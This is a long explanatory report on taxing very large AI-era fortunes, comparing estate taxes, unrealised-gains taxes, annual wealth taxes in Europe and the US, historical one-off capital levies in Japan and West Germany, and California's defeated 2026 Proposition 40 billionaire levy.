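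The estate tax takes far less than its 40 percent rate suggests. Unmarried members of the Forbes list who died paid about 7 percent of their estimated wealth. Their estates reported only 39 percent of the wealth Forbes had counted. Balkir and colleagues think this gap reflects techniques for undervaluing assets. Deductions, mainly for gifts to charity, removed more than half of the reported amount, and the tax took 39 percent of the rest. A 7 percent tax every 40 years equals less than 0.2 percent a year. Married members paid 0.8 percent because a surviving spouse inherits tax-free. Forbes may overestimate some fortunes, but its estimates would have to be far too high for the real rate to approach 40 percent.

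### Effects on innovation and on where inventors live

*Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* (Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues, 2021) uses patent records to follow American inventors from 1920 onwards as state and federal taxes changed. A state may raise taxes because its economy is in trouble, and the same trouble could reduce patenting. One of the paper's methods therefore uses only changes in federal rates, which do not depend on any single state's economy.

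They find that when inventors keep 1 percent less of each extra dollar they earn, their patents fall by about 0.8 percent. For example, if the tax rate rises from 40 to 46 percent, an inventor keeps 54 cents instead of 60, which is 10 percent less, so patents fall by about 8 percent. The average quality of patents, measured by how often later patents cite them, does not change significantly.

Higher taxes also affect where inventors live, and those from outside a state respond about ten times as strongly as those from the state itself. Other states gain much of what one state loses, but moving abroad is harder. Akcigit and colleagues cite earlier research on star inventors in which a 1 percent fall in what they keep after tax reduces the number of foreign inventors in a country by about 1 percent, and the number of native ones by only 0.03 percent. A high federal tax would therefore be more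 likely to discourage foreign AI researchers from coming than to drive American ones out.

These estimates are a poor guide to a 91 percent rate on very few people. They would predict that patents would fall by almost 80 percent if the rate rose from 37 to 91 percent, but few inventors in the 1950s can have earned enough to face the top rate. American incomes and wealth grew faster after the Second World War than before it. High top rates evidently did not stop growth, although it might have been faster without them.

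### Why these taxes miss most of an AI fortune

Income tax reaches an AI company's employees more easily than its founders. When an employee exercises a stock option, the gain usually counts as wages, so much of the $270 billion in options and share awards at Anthropic will face federal rates of up to 37 percent. Founders pay only when they sell their original shares, and at a lower rate. The top federal rate on long-term gains is 20 percent (Almazora 2026, *2027 tax brackets*), plus a 3.8 percent surcharge on investment income. A higher top income tax rate would cost employees far more than founders.

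A founder can also get cash by borrowing against shares instead of selling them. Someone who sells $1 billion of shares that originally cost almost nothing owes about $238 million in federal tax. A $1 billion loan against the same shares is not income, so the founder pays only interest. When the founder dies, US law resets the shares' cost basis (the purchase price used to calculate a gain) to their value on that day. The heirs can then sell the shares, repay the loan and owe no income tax on the growth before the founder's death. The estate tax still applies to what is left after debts.

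Commentators call this "buy, borrow, die". The law professors Fox and Liscow give the example of Elon Musk, who borrowed $1 billion from SpaceX and $500 million from banks. But in *The Rich's Real Tax Trick Isn't 'Buy, Borrow, Die'*, they argue that the phrase misses most of what is going on. They call the main strategy "buy, save, die". Rich Americans typically spend less than the cash they already receive, so they have little need to sell or borrow. The top 1 percent's new borrowing each year is only 1 to 2 percent of its economic income, according to the abstract of their research, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Role of Unrealized Gains and Borrowing* (2025). Equitable Growth's *Closing the billionaire borrowing loophole would strengthen the progressivity* cites an estimate that Americans with more than $100 million hold $8.5 trillion in unrealised gains.

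The estate tax will come late for many AI fortunes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was born in 1983 and Mark Zuckerberg in 1984, so their estates may not owe the tax until the 2060s or later. About 1 percent of the Forbes 400 die each year, and estate and gift taxes take 0.03 to 0.04 percent of the group's wealth a year.

The estate tax exemption makes almost no difference to people this rich. It is $15 million for deaths in 2026, according to the IRS, the US tax agency, and rises to $15.48 million in 2027, or $30.96 million for a couple. $15 million is less than a thousandth of an Anthropic founder's $23 billion stake. A lower exemption would tax many more families but raise hardly any more money from the founders.

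### Proposed repairs

One option is to tax unrealised gains at death. EconoFact's *The Wealth Tax Debate* (2026) describes how Canada adopted this in 1972 in place of its estate tax. If the United States made the same change at its present capital gains rate of 23.8 percent, it would give up an estate tax with a nominal rate of 40 percent, but it could collect more than three times the 7 percent that unmarried billionaires have actually paid. If it charged both taxes, the gains tax would take about $5.5 billion of a $23 billion stake that was almost entirely gain, and the estate tax would take 40 percent of the remaining $17.5 billion. The combined 54 percent is equivalent to about 1.9 percent a year over 40 years.

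A tax on borrowing would treat a loan against shares as if the owner had sold some of them. Tax Notes published a version of this proposal, along with a national survey in which most respondents supported it. The tax would stop founders from living on untaxed gains, but it wouldn't apply to those who don't borrow. By Fox and Liscow's figures, it would therefore miss most untaxed gains.

Taxing unrealised gains every year would slow a fortune's growth before its owner sells or dies. With a 23.8 percent tax, a fortune earning 7 percent a year would double its share of wealth in about 54 years instead of 24. A fortune earning 40 percent would double its share in three years instead of 2.3. After a fall like that of AI shares in late 2026, owners could owe tax on gains they had already lost. Refunds would fix this, but many owners would claim them at once in a slump, when other tax revenue was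 falling.

An Illinois proposal to tax billionaires' unrealised gains at 4.95 percent stalled in the legislature. A federal version would face a constitutional challenge, because the US Constitution makes it very difficult to levy direct taxes other than income taxes. In 2024 the Supreme Court avoided deciding whether a gain counts as income before the owner sells the asset.

Raising the capital gains rate would be simpler. OpenAI suggested "higher taxes on capital gains at the top" in April 2026 (Angelo 2026, *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*). But as long as gains on assets held until death escape income tax, a higher rate gives founders another reason never to sell.

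### The Swiss vote of November 2025

On 30 November 2025, Swiss voters rejected a 50 percent tax on inheritances above 50 million Swiss francs ($62 million). The youth wing of the Socialist Party had proposed the tax to pay for climate policy. Reuters' *Swiss voters reject proposed tax on super rich* (2025) reported that 78 percent voted against it, more than the two-thirds that polls had indicated. The tax lost in every canton on a turnout of about 43 percent, according to Le News' *Swiss voters deliver a double no on inheritance tax on super rich* (2025).

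If a fortune were inherited once every 40 years, the tax would have equalled an annual tax of about 1.7 percent. It also covered gifts and allowed no exemptions, which would have closed some of the gaps in the American system. The government and most parties opposed it, and Swissinfo (2025) described a well-funded campaign that warned of capital flight and disruption to businesses.

Swiss voters had already rejected a 20 percent tax on estates above 2 million francs in 2015, with 71 percent against, according to Baker McKenzie's *Swiss voters reject federal inheritance tax initiative* (2025). The 2025 proposal would have affected far fewer people but lost by a wider margin, perhaps because its rate was much higher.

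## Annual taxes on wealth

Income and inheritance taxes leave most of an AI fortune untaxed because its owner rarely sells shares and may live for decades. An annual wealth tax takes a percentage of net worth above a threshold, so a founder whose shares rise in price owes more tax even without selling any. Most European countries that had such a tax have abolished it, but politicians in France and the United States keep proposing new ones.

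### How governments assess the tax

Norway has taxed wealth since 1892. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Norway's lesson for Europe on wealth taxes* (2025), people there pay 1 percent on net worth between 1.76 million and 20.7 million kroner ($174,000 to $2 million) and 1.1 percent above that. About 12 percent of the population paid the tax in 2023. Blandhol's *Curbing Tax Flight?* (2025) explains that banks and other institutions report most domestic assets directly to the tax office.

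The tax office discounts the year-end price of listed shares by 20 percent and the value of main homes by 75 percent, and owners can deduct their debts. Someone whose only asset is 100 million kroner of listed shares is therefore taxed on 80 million and pays about 842,000 kroner, or 0.84 percent of the shares' market value.

In Switzerland, the cantons (states) and municipalities charge the wealth tax, and residents declare their own wealth. Tax offices cannot normally look into bank accounts, but they ask questions when someone's declared wealth changes in a way that doesn't fit their income. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues, 2022) reports that the tax brings in 3.9 percent of all Swiss tax revenue, compared with 1.1 percent in Norway. Thresholds are low enough that about a third of taxpayers in the cantons of Lucerne and Bern are above them. The wealth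 tax partly makes up for Switzerland's lack of a capital gains tax.

### Why most European countries dropped it

Thirteen members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxed net worth in 1995. By 2018 only Switzerland, Norway, Spain and France still raised money this way, and France had just replaced its general wealth tax with one on real estate. The usual reasons for dropping the taxes, according to EconoFact, were that they were hard to administer, raised little and seemed to drive capital abroad. In ten of the thirteen countries, the tax raised less than 0.6 percent of total tax revenue in 1995.

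Exemptions and poor valuations were part of the problem. From 1997 Sweden exempted the controlling owners of listed companies because it feared they would leave, which left some of its largest fortunes untaxed. A similar exemption for founders today would leave almost nothing of an AI fortune to tax. In Germany, the tax office used decades-old values for real estate but current prices for shares. The constitutional court ruled in 1995 that this was unequal treatment, and the government let the tax lapse rather than revalue every property.

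### How taxpayers respond

A higher wealth tax can shrink reported wealth because owners may save less, move away, or report less than they have. Lower saving may reduce investment, whereas a tax office can stop much under-reporting by getting its information from banks.

Denmark cut its top wealth tax rate from 2.2 to 1 percent, starting in 1989, and abolished the tax in 1997. *Wealth Taxation and Wealth Accumulation* (Katrine Jakobsen, Gabriel Zucman and two co-authors, 2020) compared people who gained from the first reform with similar people who did not. For instance, the reform doubled the tax threshold for married couples but not for single people. According to a summary by Brülhart and colleagues, a tax cut of one percentage point raised taxable wealth after eight years by 25 percent among the richest 1 percent and by 17 percent among the next 1 percent. Part of this increase would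 happen even if people didn't change their behaviour, because someone who keeps an extra 1 percent of their wealth every year for eight years ends up about 8 percent richer.

The Swiss response was larger. Brülhart and colleagues compared cantons that changed their rates at different times between 2003 and 2015, and found that a cut of one percentage point raised reported wealth by 43 percent after about six years. Swiss rates do not go much above 1 percent, so this figure is extrapolated from much smaller cuts.

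They traced the extra wealth using individual tax records from two cantons. Lucerne halved its rate in 2009, while Bern narrowly rejected a larger reform and cut its rate by only about 14 percent. People moving to Lucerne accounted for about 24 percent of the difference, and rising house prices for 21 percent. Saving, including the money that the tax no longer took, explained at most 6 percent. The other 49 percent was financial assets that existing residents now reported. Their earnings had not changed, so they had most likely been hiding some of these assets before. Even the largest Swiss tax cuts do not seem to have paid for themselves.

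Spain restored its wealth tax in 2011 after a three-year suspension, and let its regions set the rates. In Catalonia, taxable wealth fell within four years by the equivalent of 32 percent for each percentage point of tax, mostly because owners rearranged their assets to qualify for exemptions, such as the one for family businesses. *Wealth Tax Mobility and Tax Coordination* (Agrawal, Foremny and Martínez-Toledano, 2025) found that the number of wealthy people in Madrid, which charged no wealth tax, rose by 10 percent relative to other regions within five years.

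Hiding wealth is harder in Norway, where the reporting leaves negligible error in the data, according to *Behavioral responses to wealth taxation in Norway* (2023). But people can still avoid the tax by moving abroad. In 2022 a new government raised the top wealth tax rate from 0.85 to 1.1 percent and also increased the tax on dividends. Blandhol compared households worth more than 100 million kroner with households worth 15 to 25 million, whose average wealth tax hardly changed. The share leaving Norway each year rose from 0.2 percent to more than 2 percent in the richer group and barely changed in the other. Those who left were on average twice as rich as those who stayed, and 41 percent of them actively owned a firm. After an owner left, the firm's revenue fell by 12.6 percent compared with firms whose owners remained.

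*Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2024) found a much weaker response in Scandinavian records. It estimates that an extra percentage point of wealth tax reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 percent, and that their departures lower the economy's output by 0.1 percent. Norway lost about 2 percent of its richest households in one year after raising its wealth tax by only a quarter of a percentage point. The higher dividend tax probably contributed, as did a treaty that frees people from Norwegian tax the day they move to Switzerland.

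How much this cost Norway is uncertain. In Blandhol's model, output eventually falls by 1.3 percent and wealth tax revenue by more than 80 percent as entrepreneurs keep leaving. But so far revenue has risen to 0.6 percent of GDP despite the departures. The people who left in 2022 had paid only 2.3 percent of the tax in 2021. Unless many more leave, the model's revenue prediction looks too pessimistic.

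### Zucman's minimum tax

In a 2024 report for the G20 group of large economies, Zucman proposed that every billionaire pay at least 2 percent of their wealth in tax each year. Income tax would count towards the 2 percent. A founder with $10 billion who had paid $20 million in income tax would owe another $180 million. Someone with $1 billion who had paid the same amount would owe nothing more. The proposal therefore targets people whose wealth produces little taxable income, including most AI founders.

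The French version applies to fortunes above €100 million, or about 1,800 taxpayers, according to The Local's *How Norway's wealth tax drove out the rich without breaking the bank* (2025). Zucman expected it to raise about €20 billion a year. Other French economists expected closer to €5 billion because they thought many owners would leave or rearrange their assets.

The National Assembly passed the tax in February 2025 by 116 votes to 39, with most members absent, and the Senate rejected it in June. In October 2025 the Assembly voted it down by 228 to 172. Parliament settled for a narrower charge on personal assets in holding companies. The government expected this charge to raise barely €1 billion.

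The left proposed the Zucman tax again in the 2027 budget. On 16 October 2026 the Assembly rejected several versions of it, along with a return of the old wealth tax (Boursorama, *Budget : l'Assemblée rejette la taxe Zucman sur les "ultrariches"*, 2026). The right and centre majority in the Senate also rejected the tax in November (Jacquot, *Budget 2027 : le Sénat écarte à nouveau la taxe Zucman*, 2026). On 2 December the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, was ready to pass the budget without a vote (Public Sénat, *Budget 2027 : Sébastien Lecornu prêt à avoir recours au 49.3*, 2026). The tax now has little chance before the 2027 presidential election, and Boursorama's *Budget : la taxe Zucman enflamme les débats à l'Assemblée* (2026) describes a parliamentary debate already about that election.

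### The US federal bills

Members of the US Congress have introduced two bills for an annual wealth tax. Senator Elizabeth Warren's bill would tax the richest 260,000 households, while the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna would tax only billionaires. The table uses figures from an Inequality.org article by Collins (2026), who campaigns for such taxes. The last row applies the rates to a fortune the size of an Anthropic founder's stake on the first day of trading.

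| | Warren | Sanders and Khanna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual rate | 2% above $50 million, 3% above $1 billion | 5% above $1 billion |
| Households | 260,000 | 938 |
| Estimated revenue over ten years | $6.2 trillion | $4.4 trillion |
| Tax on giving up citizenship | 40% of net worth above $50 million | 60% of taxable net worth |
| First-year tax on $23 billion | $679 million | $1.1 billion |

The Tax Foundation, a conservative think tank, estimates that avoidance would reduce revenue from the Sanders and Khanna bill to about $3.3 trillion. In May 2026 EconoFact judged that neither bill had enough support to pass.

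### Valuing unlisted shares

Anthropic and SpaceX now have market prices, but many AI companies don't, and their founders may become billionaires years before the companies are listed. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, said in 2025 that he could not pay Zucman's tax because his wealth was in unlisted shares. The owner of a €1 billion stake would owe €20 million a year, even if the company paid no dividend.

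A tax office can value such a company with a formula. Norway uses book value, which is roughly a company's assets minus its debts, as recorded in its accounts. Blandhol cites an estimate that book value averaged about 70 percent of market value in 2021. The gap would be far larger for an AI company. Suppose a start-up has raised $10 billion and spent $6 billion of it on salaries and rented chips, and investors value it at $100 billion. Its book value may be only the remaining $4 billion, so the owners would pay tax on 4 percent of what their shares are worth. A formula based on profits could give an even lower value, since Anthropic was still making an operating loss shortly before investors valued it at more than a trillion dollars.

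The price in the latest funding round is usually a better guide. But investors in these rounds often receive special rights, such as getting their money back first if the company fails, and founders' ordinary shares are worth less because they lack those rights. A founder can also delay the next round to avoid a higher valuation.

Deferring the tax helps owners who have valuable shares but little cash. Norway's 2026 budget introduced a permanent deferral scheme, according to the Norwegian Government's *Main tax policy features*. Schjødt's *Norway proposes permanent wealth tax deferral scheme* reports that, under the terms proposed in 2025, owners could wait up to three years at 9.25 percent interest without offering security. A founder who deferred $600 million would owe about $780 million after three years. If shares worth $600 million at the start had risen by 40 percent a year, they would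 now be worth $1.65 billion, and the founder would have gained by waiting. If the company had collapsed, the founder might be unable to pay and the government would have no collateral.

Some owners can pay the tax without this help. Norway's statistics office found that entrepreneurs generally have enough cash to pay the country's wealth tax, though this finding applies to a rate of only 1.1 percent.

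Zucman has suggested letting founders pay in shares. With a 2 percent tax, a founder would hand over 2 percent of their shares, and no one would have to value them unless the fortune was close to the threshold. But if founders could choose between cash and shares, they would pay cash when the official valuation was too low and shares when it was too high, so the government would always get the less valuable payment. Letting the tax office choose would solve this. Payment in shares would also make the government a part-owner of the company, as would a levy that AI companies themselves paid in stock.

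### Owners who leave

Norway taxes emigrants' unrealised gains above 3 million kroner at 37.8 percent. They can pay at once, in interest-free instalments over 12 years, or in full after 12 years with interest, according to the accounting firm PwC. Until 2024, many could put off paying indefinitely. This exit tax collects what Norway would otherwise lose on past gains, but emigrants still escape the wealth tax in later years.

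In Blandhol's model, an additional charge of 1 percent of a firm's market value when its owner leaves Norway would keep enough productive owners in the country to turn the reform's effect on output positive. Norwegian politics may be moving toward lighter taxes instead. In 2026 a divided tax commission recommended a lower wealth tax and a somewhat softer exit tax, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Slik vil skattekommisjonen endre skattene*.

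The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so they could escape a federal wealth tax only by giving up their citizenship, which already triggers an exit tax. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates believes a billionaire's tax is the only option*, reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and former chief executive Eric Schmidt moved to low-tax states while California was considering Proposition 40, its one-off tax on billionaires. Moving to another state would not have let them avoid the Warren or Sanders tax, because both would be federal.

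Even the exit taxes in these bills might not keep a young founder who cared only about money from leaving. Paying 5 percent of a fortune every year for about 18 years leaves 40 percent of what the founder would otherwise have had, the same as paying the 60 percent exit tax at the start. Under the Warren bill, with its 3 percent rate and 40 percent exit tax, the break-even point comes after about 17 years. A founder in their early forties who expected the tax to last for life would therefore gain by leaving immediately, if the new country charged no similar tax. Most people have other reasons to stay, and many would expect a later Congress to repeal the tax.

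Governments can also agree on a minimum rate, so that owners gain nothing by moving. Spain did this among its regions in 2022 by creating a national tax on fortunes above €3 million and letting taxpayers subtract what they had paid to their region. Madrid residents with fortunes that large now had to pay either way, so Madrid began collecting the money itself. Zucman wants a similar arrangement between countries, in which participating governments would tax former residents who move to a country that does not take part.

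In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that AI will make such coordination essential. They reason that production now requires both capital and workers, so as owners accumulate more machines, each additional machine earns less and wages rise, which limits inequality. If AI and robots could replace workers entirely, this limit would disappear, and the families that owned and saved the most would keep pulling further ahead. Companies that needed no local workforce could also move more easily to wherever taxes were lowest. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steeply progressive global tax on capital could then prevent extreme inequality.

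Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, also expect capital to replace labour. In their framework, once AI can do every essential task, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of physical capital such as compute and robots. Wage taxes would then raise almost nothing.

Both arguments depend on AI doing nearly all work, and any country that stayed out of a worldwide tax would gain a strong advantage. Coordination between countries matters less for the largest AI fortunes of 2026, because the ten richest people in the world are all US citizens. The United States could tax them without other countries' agreement, if its constitution allowed it.

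### The US Constitution

The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states in proportion to their populations, a rule called apportionment. Suppose a wealth tax on billionaires had to raise $100 billion, and two states each had 10 percent of the population. The billionaires in each state would have to pay a total of $10 billion. If those in one state owned $1 trillion and those in the other owned $50 billion, the first group would pay a rate of 1 percent and the second would pay 20 percent. A state without billionaires could not pay its share.

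The Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax on these grounds in 1895, and the Sixteenth Amendment of 1913 then exempted taxes on incomes from apportionment. That exemption doesn't cover wealth, so the dispute is about whether a tax on net worth is direct. Supporters of a wealth tax argue that the framers used "direct taxes" to mean little more than taxes on land and taxes of a fixed amount per person. In 1796 the Court allowed a tax on carriages without apportionment. But net worth includes land, which complicates this argument. The estate tax avoids the problem because the courts treat it as a tax on transferring property, not on owning it.

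In *Moore v. United States* (2024), an American couple who owned about 13 percent of an Indian company challenged a tax bill of about $15,000 on profits the company had earned but not paid out. They argued that they had received no income. The Supreme Court ruled against them 7–2, because the company had received the income and Congress could attribute it to the shareholders. The majority explicitly left open whether Congress may tax wealth or unrealised gains, but four of the nine justices wrote that a gain must be realised before it counts as income.

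A fifth vote on the Supreme Court would be enough to block a tax on unrealised gains, and an annual wealth tax is harder to defend as an income tax. The Court would therefore probably strike down a wealth tax unless it accepted a narrow definition of a direct tax. The apportionment rule applies only to federal taxes, so it does not prevent states from taxing wealth.

### What a low rate does to a fast-growing fortune

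*Progressive Wealth Taxation* (2019), by Emmanuel Saez and Zucman, estimates how much the richest Americans would have had in 2018 if the government had taxed wealth above $1 billion at 3 percent a year since 1982 and nobody had changed their behaviour. Bill Gates would have had about $36 billion instead of $97 billion, Jeff Bezos $87 billion instead of $160 billion, and Mark Zuckerberg $44 billion instead of $61 billion. The tax would have reduced Gates's fortune by almost two-thirds and Zuckerberg's by little more than a quarter, because Gates had been a billionaire for about thirty years and Zuckerberg for about ten.

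Most AI fortunes are newer still. If a fortune grows by 40 percent a year while total wealth grows by 4 percent, its share of total wealth doubles in 2.3 years. Zucman's 2 percent tax would lengthen that to 2.5 years, and the 5 percent tax in the Sanders and Khanna bill would lengthen it to 2.8. If the fortune returned 7 percent a year instead, a 5 percent tax would halve its share in about 30 years. Critics can fairly say that these taxes would do little to limit the fortunes that worry people most, at least while those fortunes are growing this fast.

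Supporters can reply that they mainly want revenue or fairness. The Warren bill would raise an estimated $620 billion a year. Gates himself told the Financial Times that AI would require taxes on billionaires, because philanthropy is voluntary and cannot serve as a safety net.

The fairness argument starts from a finding by Balkir and colleagues, disputed by Splinter, that the 400 richest Americans pay a lower tax rate than the population as a whole. Farka (2026) reports in *Taxing Wealth* that the richest 100 of them paid the least, 22 percent of their economic income. A wealth tax could close this gap for a slow-growing fortune. If $100 billion grows to $107 billion, a 2 percent tax takes $2.1 billion, or about 30 percent of the gain. If it grows to $140 billion, the tax takes $2.8 billion, or only 7 percent of the gain.

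EconoFact cites an estimate that a 2 percent tax on fortunes above $50 million, with the money going to poorer households, would reduce GDP by 2 percent. Another study found that a wealth tax could raise GDP if it replaced taxes on income from capital. Suppose two people each own $10 million, and one earns 2 percent a year while the other earns 20 percent. A 25 percent tax on those earnings takes $50,000 from the first and $500,000 from the second. A wealth tax of 2.75 percent raises the same total but takes $275,000 from each, so it leaves more money with the owner who uses it more productively, who is also the one whose fortune is growing faster.

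## One-off levies on wealth

A capital levy is a tax on net worth that a government charges once, though owners may pay it over many years. Because it comes only once, its rate can be far higher than that of an annual wealth tax. After the Second World War, Japan charged up to 90 percent on the largest fortunes and West Germany charged 50 percent. In November 2026, California voters rejected a 5 percent levy on the state's billionaires.

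### Why a levy might do little harm

An annual wealth tax lowers the reward for saving, so people may save less. A one-off levy on wealth that people already own cannot have this effect. Under a 5 percent levy, someone with $10 million on the valuation date owes $500,000 whatever they do next, and keeps everything they save afterwards.

This argument works only if owners do not see the levy coming and believe it will never recur. With enough warning, they can hide their wealth or move it abroad. If they expect more levies, they will treat them like an annual tax. For example, a one-in-ten chance each year of another 5 percent levy has the same expected cost as an annual tax of 0.5 percent. A government that has just raised a lot of money with little apparent harm has an obvious reason to do it again. Keen (2013), writing for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), adds that a surprise levy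 can make investors distrust the rest of the tax system. They may wonder, for instance, whether the government will also stop letting them deduct the cost of past investments.

The economist Barry Eichengreen suggested a partial solution in *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice* (1989). If a government imposes a levy only after a rare event that the government did not cause, such as a major war, owners have little reason to expect another levy soon. An AI boom is a weaker justification because founders make their fortunes by building successful companies, and a levy would lead later founders to expect the same if they succeeded.

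### The levies after the First World War

The idea came from Britain, but Italy and Germany were the first to use it, according to Kędrzyński. Economics Observatory lists Austria, Hungary and Czechoslovakia among the other countries that charged levies after the First World War. Most of these levies disappointed their supporters. Keen writes that they rarely raised much, and that long public debates gave owners time to move their money abroad.

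Eichengreen's explanation is mainly political. A levy takes a large amount from an influential group, so a democratic parliament is unlikely to pass one quickly. Inflation also helped the owners in Germany and Austria, who could pay in instalments with money that was rapidly losing value. The only success he found was in Japan after the Second World War, when the country was under military occupation and wealthy opponents could not delay the law.

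Eichengreen's study became influential in 2013, when economists were discussing levies as a way to pay off debts from the global financial crisis. The IMF relied on it to conclude that past levies had mostly failed to reduce government debt (O'Donovan, *One-off wealth taxes*, 2021). But many countries also charged levies after the Second World War, including France, Belgium, Norway and Denmark. *Taxing Wealth and Enrichment* (2026), a study of the French levy of 1945, points out that few reviews cover these postwar levies. There was probably more than one success, since West Germany's levy raised money for three decades.

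### Japan, 1946–47

Japan's government made wealth hard to move before taxing it. In February 1946 it froze bank deposits and required people to pay their old banknotes into the banks, which stopped them from hoarding cash. It then used 3 March 1946 as the valuation date and had households register their assets. By the time parliament passed the levy in November, it was too late for most owners to avoid it.

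According to Ericson's *The Wealth of Zaibatsu Owner Families* (2021), the levy applied to net assets above 100,000 yen, which only about 3 percent of Japanese people had. Sources usually give the lowest rate as 25 percent, though Ericson puts it at 10 percent. The rate on assets above 15 million yen was 90 percent. The finance ministry added up each household's wealth, so rich families could not lower their rate by dividing property among relatives. Families could pay in shares, bonds and real estate as well as cash.

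The ministry wanted the money to repay the government's war bonds. For the American occupation authorities, the levy's main purpose was to break up concentrations of economic power, according to one of their financial advisers.

The ten largest *zaibatsu* family groups lost about 630 million yen, or 85 percent of their taxable assets. Mitsui Takanaga, who headed one of the eleven Mitsui families, declared 47 million yen and lost 87 percent of it. Ericson cites an estimate that the wealth of *zaibatsu* family members fell from 308 to 47 times the average wealth of people below the threshold. The estimate is rough because it assumes that people below the threshold owned 50,000 yen each.

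Ericson argues that the levy cost these families more than the dissolution of their business groups, because the authorities paid them cash for the shares they had to give up. Inflation cost them even more. Between 1945 and 1950, their net assets fell by 17 percent in yen but by 97 percent in real value.

The levy also probably missed the shares that families held through their holding companies, because it exempted companies. The Mitsui families alone had about 630 million yen in such shares, as much as all ten groups paid. A levy on AI founders would need to count shares held through companies and trusts.

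### West Germany, 1952

West Germany's levy was part of the Burden Sharing Act of 1952. The war had destroyed some people's property but not others', and millions of refugees had lost everything they owned in the east. The currency reform of June 1948 then wiped out most savings but left the owners of land, buildings and companies largely unharmed. The levy took 50 percent of net assets above a small exemption, valued just after the reform, and the government used the money to compensate people who had lost property.

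Owners could pay the levy in quarterly instalments over up to 30 years. Someone with 1 million marks in 1948 owed 500,000 marks, or about 17,000 marks a year if they spread it evenly over the full 30 years. That was 1.7 percent of the original assets, which many owners could pay out of income without selling assets. If the assets grew by 7 percent a year, including inflation, the annual payment fell to less than 0.9 percent of their value after ten years and about 0.2 percent after thirty.

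If the instalments had carried no interest, the levy would have cost such an owner the same as paying 21 percent at the start. Spreading payments over many years would help the owner of a fast-growing fortune far more. At a return of 40 percent a year, a 50 percent levy on the same interest-free terms would cost the same as paying about 4 percent at the start.

The levy raised roughly 42 billion marks in total. It worked well as a source of revenue, partly because it was gentle enough for owners to tolerate. But it did not prevent industrial families such as the Quandts and the Flicks from building much larger fortunes during the postwar boom. Japan's levy did far more to reduce the largest fortunes.

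### What Proposition 40 would have charged

SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, a health workers' union, proposed California's Proposition 40 to replace federal health funding that Congress had cut. According to the California Secretary of State's official voter guide, *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*, billionaires who lived in California on 1 January 2026 would have owed 5 percent of their worldwide net worth, excluding real estate and most pensions. Ninety percent of the money would have gone to health care. Supporters counted about 200 such billionaires.

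According to the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides*, the rate applied to the whole fortune, not only the part above $1 billion. To avoid a sudden jump at the threshold, the rate rose from zero at $1 billion to 5 percent at $1.1 billion. A fortune of $1.05 billion would have owed 2.5 percent, or about $26 million.

The valuation date was 31 December 2026, and payment was due in 2027. Owners could also pay in five yearly instalments, with a charge of 7.5 percent a year on the unpaid balance. An Anthropic founder living in California with a $23 billion stake on the valuation date would have owed $1.15 billion if paying at once, or $1.32 billion in total if paying in instalments. If the founder sold shares to pay at once, the sale would have been subject to federal capital gains tax, so the founder would have had to sell about $1.5 billion of shares, and more to cover state income tax.

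The full text, in the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, set the value of an unlisted company at book value plus 7.5 times average yearly profit, but normally not below the price in any funding round of the previous two years. A start-up with a book value of $4 billion that had recently raised money at a valuation of $100 billion would therefore have counted as worth $100 billion.

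The text also presumed that an owner's share of an unlisted company was at least as large as their share of the votes. Suppose a founder held 3 percent of the shares and 30 percent of the votes in that start-up. The tax office would have valued the stake at $30 billion unless an appraisal clearly proved it was worth $3 billion. The rule guarded against hidden ownership, but it could have been expensive for a founder who could not meet this standard of proof.

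Founders who did not own enough listed shares to cover the tax could have deferred it. The state would then have taken 5 percent of whatever they later withdrew from the company or received for their shares, and their heirs would have had to settle the rest. A founder who deferred the tax on a $2 billion stake would have owed nothing if the company failed before paying anything out. If the founder had later sold the stake for $20 billion, the state would have received $1 billion instead of the $100 million due without deferral.

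### Departures and revenue estimates

To prevent last-minute avoidance, the drafters counted most large gifts made after 15 October 2025 as still belonging to the giver. But they tested residence on 1 January 2026, which left people eleven weeks to move away. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had begun leaving before the deadline, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). In *Billionaire Tax Explained*, the California Budget and Policy Center expected a court challenge to the residence date because voters would be approving it ten months after it had passed.

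The union predicted revenue of about $100 billion. That is 5 percent of the $2 trillion that supporters said the billionaires owned, so the estimate left little room for avoidance or falling share prices. Newsweek cites a Hoover Institution paper that estimated $30 billion, partly because owners of nearly 30 percent of the taxable wealth had already left. After subtracting the future income tax that the state would lose from billionaires who moved away, the paper concluded that the state would lose $38.9 billion overall.

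Both Hoover figures can be right only if departures cost the state almost $69 billion in income tax. A paper co-written by one of the measure's drafters estimates that California's billionaires pay about $3.2 billion a year in state income tax. At that rate, $69 billion is more than 21 years of their payments. The Hoover result therefore requires either a very large, permanent exodus or much higher tax payments than the paper estimates.

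California's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office expected the levy to raise tens of billions of dollars, with a possible loss of less than $1 billion a year in income tax. On those figures, the lost income tax would probably have taken decades to add up to what the levy raised. The drafters' estimate of $100 billion still looks too high, given how many owners had reportedly left the state.

### The campaign and the vote

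Opponents raised more than $333 million through their main committee, about ten times as much as supporters. Brin alone gave more than $100 million. Supporters put his fortune at nearly $300 billion in the voter guide, so a 5 percent levy would have cost him about $15 billion if he still counted as a resident. Spending even hundreds of millions of dollars to defeat the measure made financial sense for people facing bills this large.

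Some of the money supported two rival measures, Propositions 41 and 42. If either had won more "yes" votes than Proposition 40, courts could have blocked the levy even if a majority had approved it. Proposition 42 banned new taxes on financial assets. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026) report in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* that billionaires put $159 million into it. Advertisements presented the measure as protection for ordinary people's pensions and retirement accounts.

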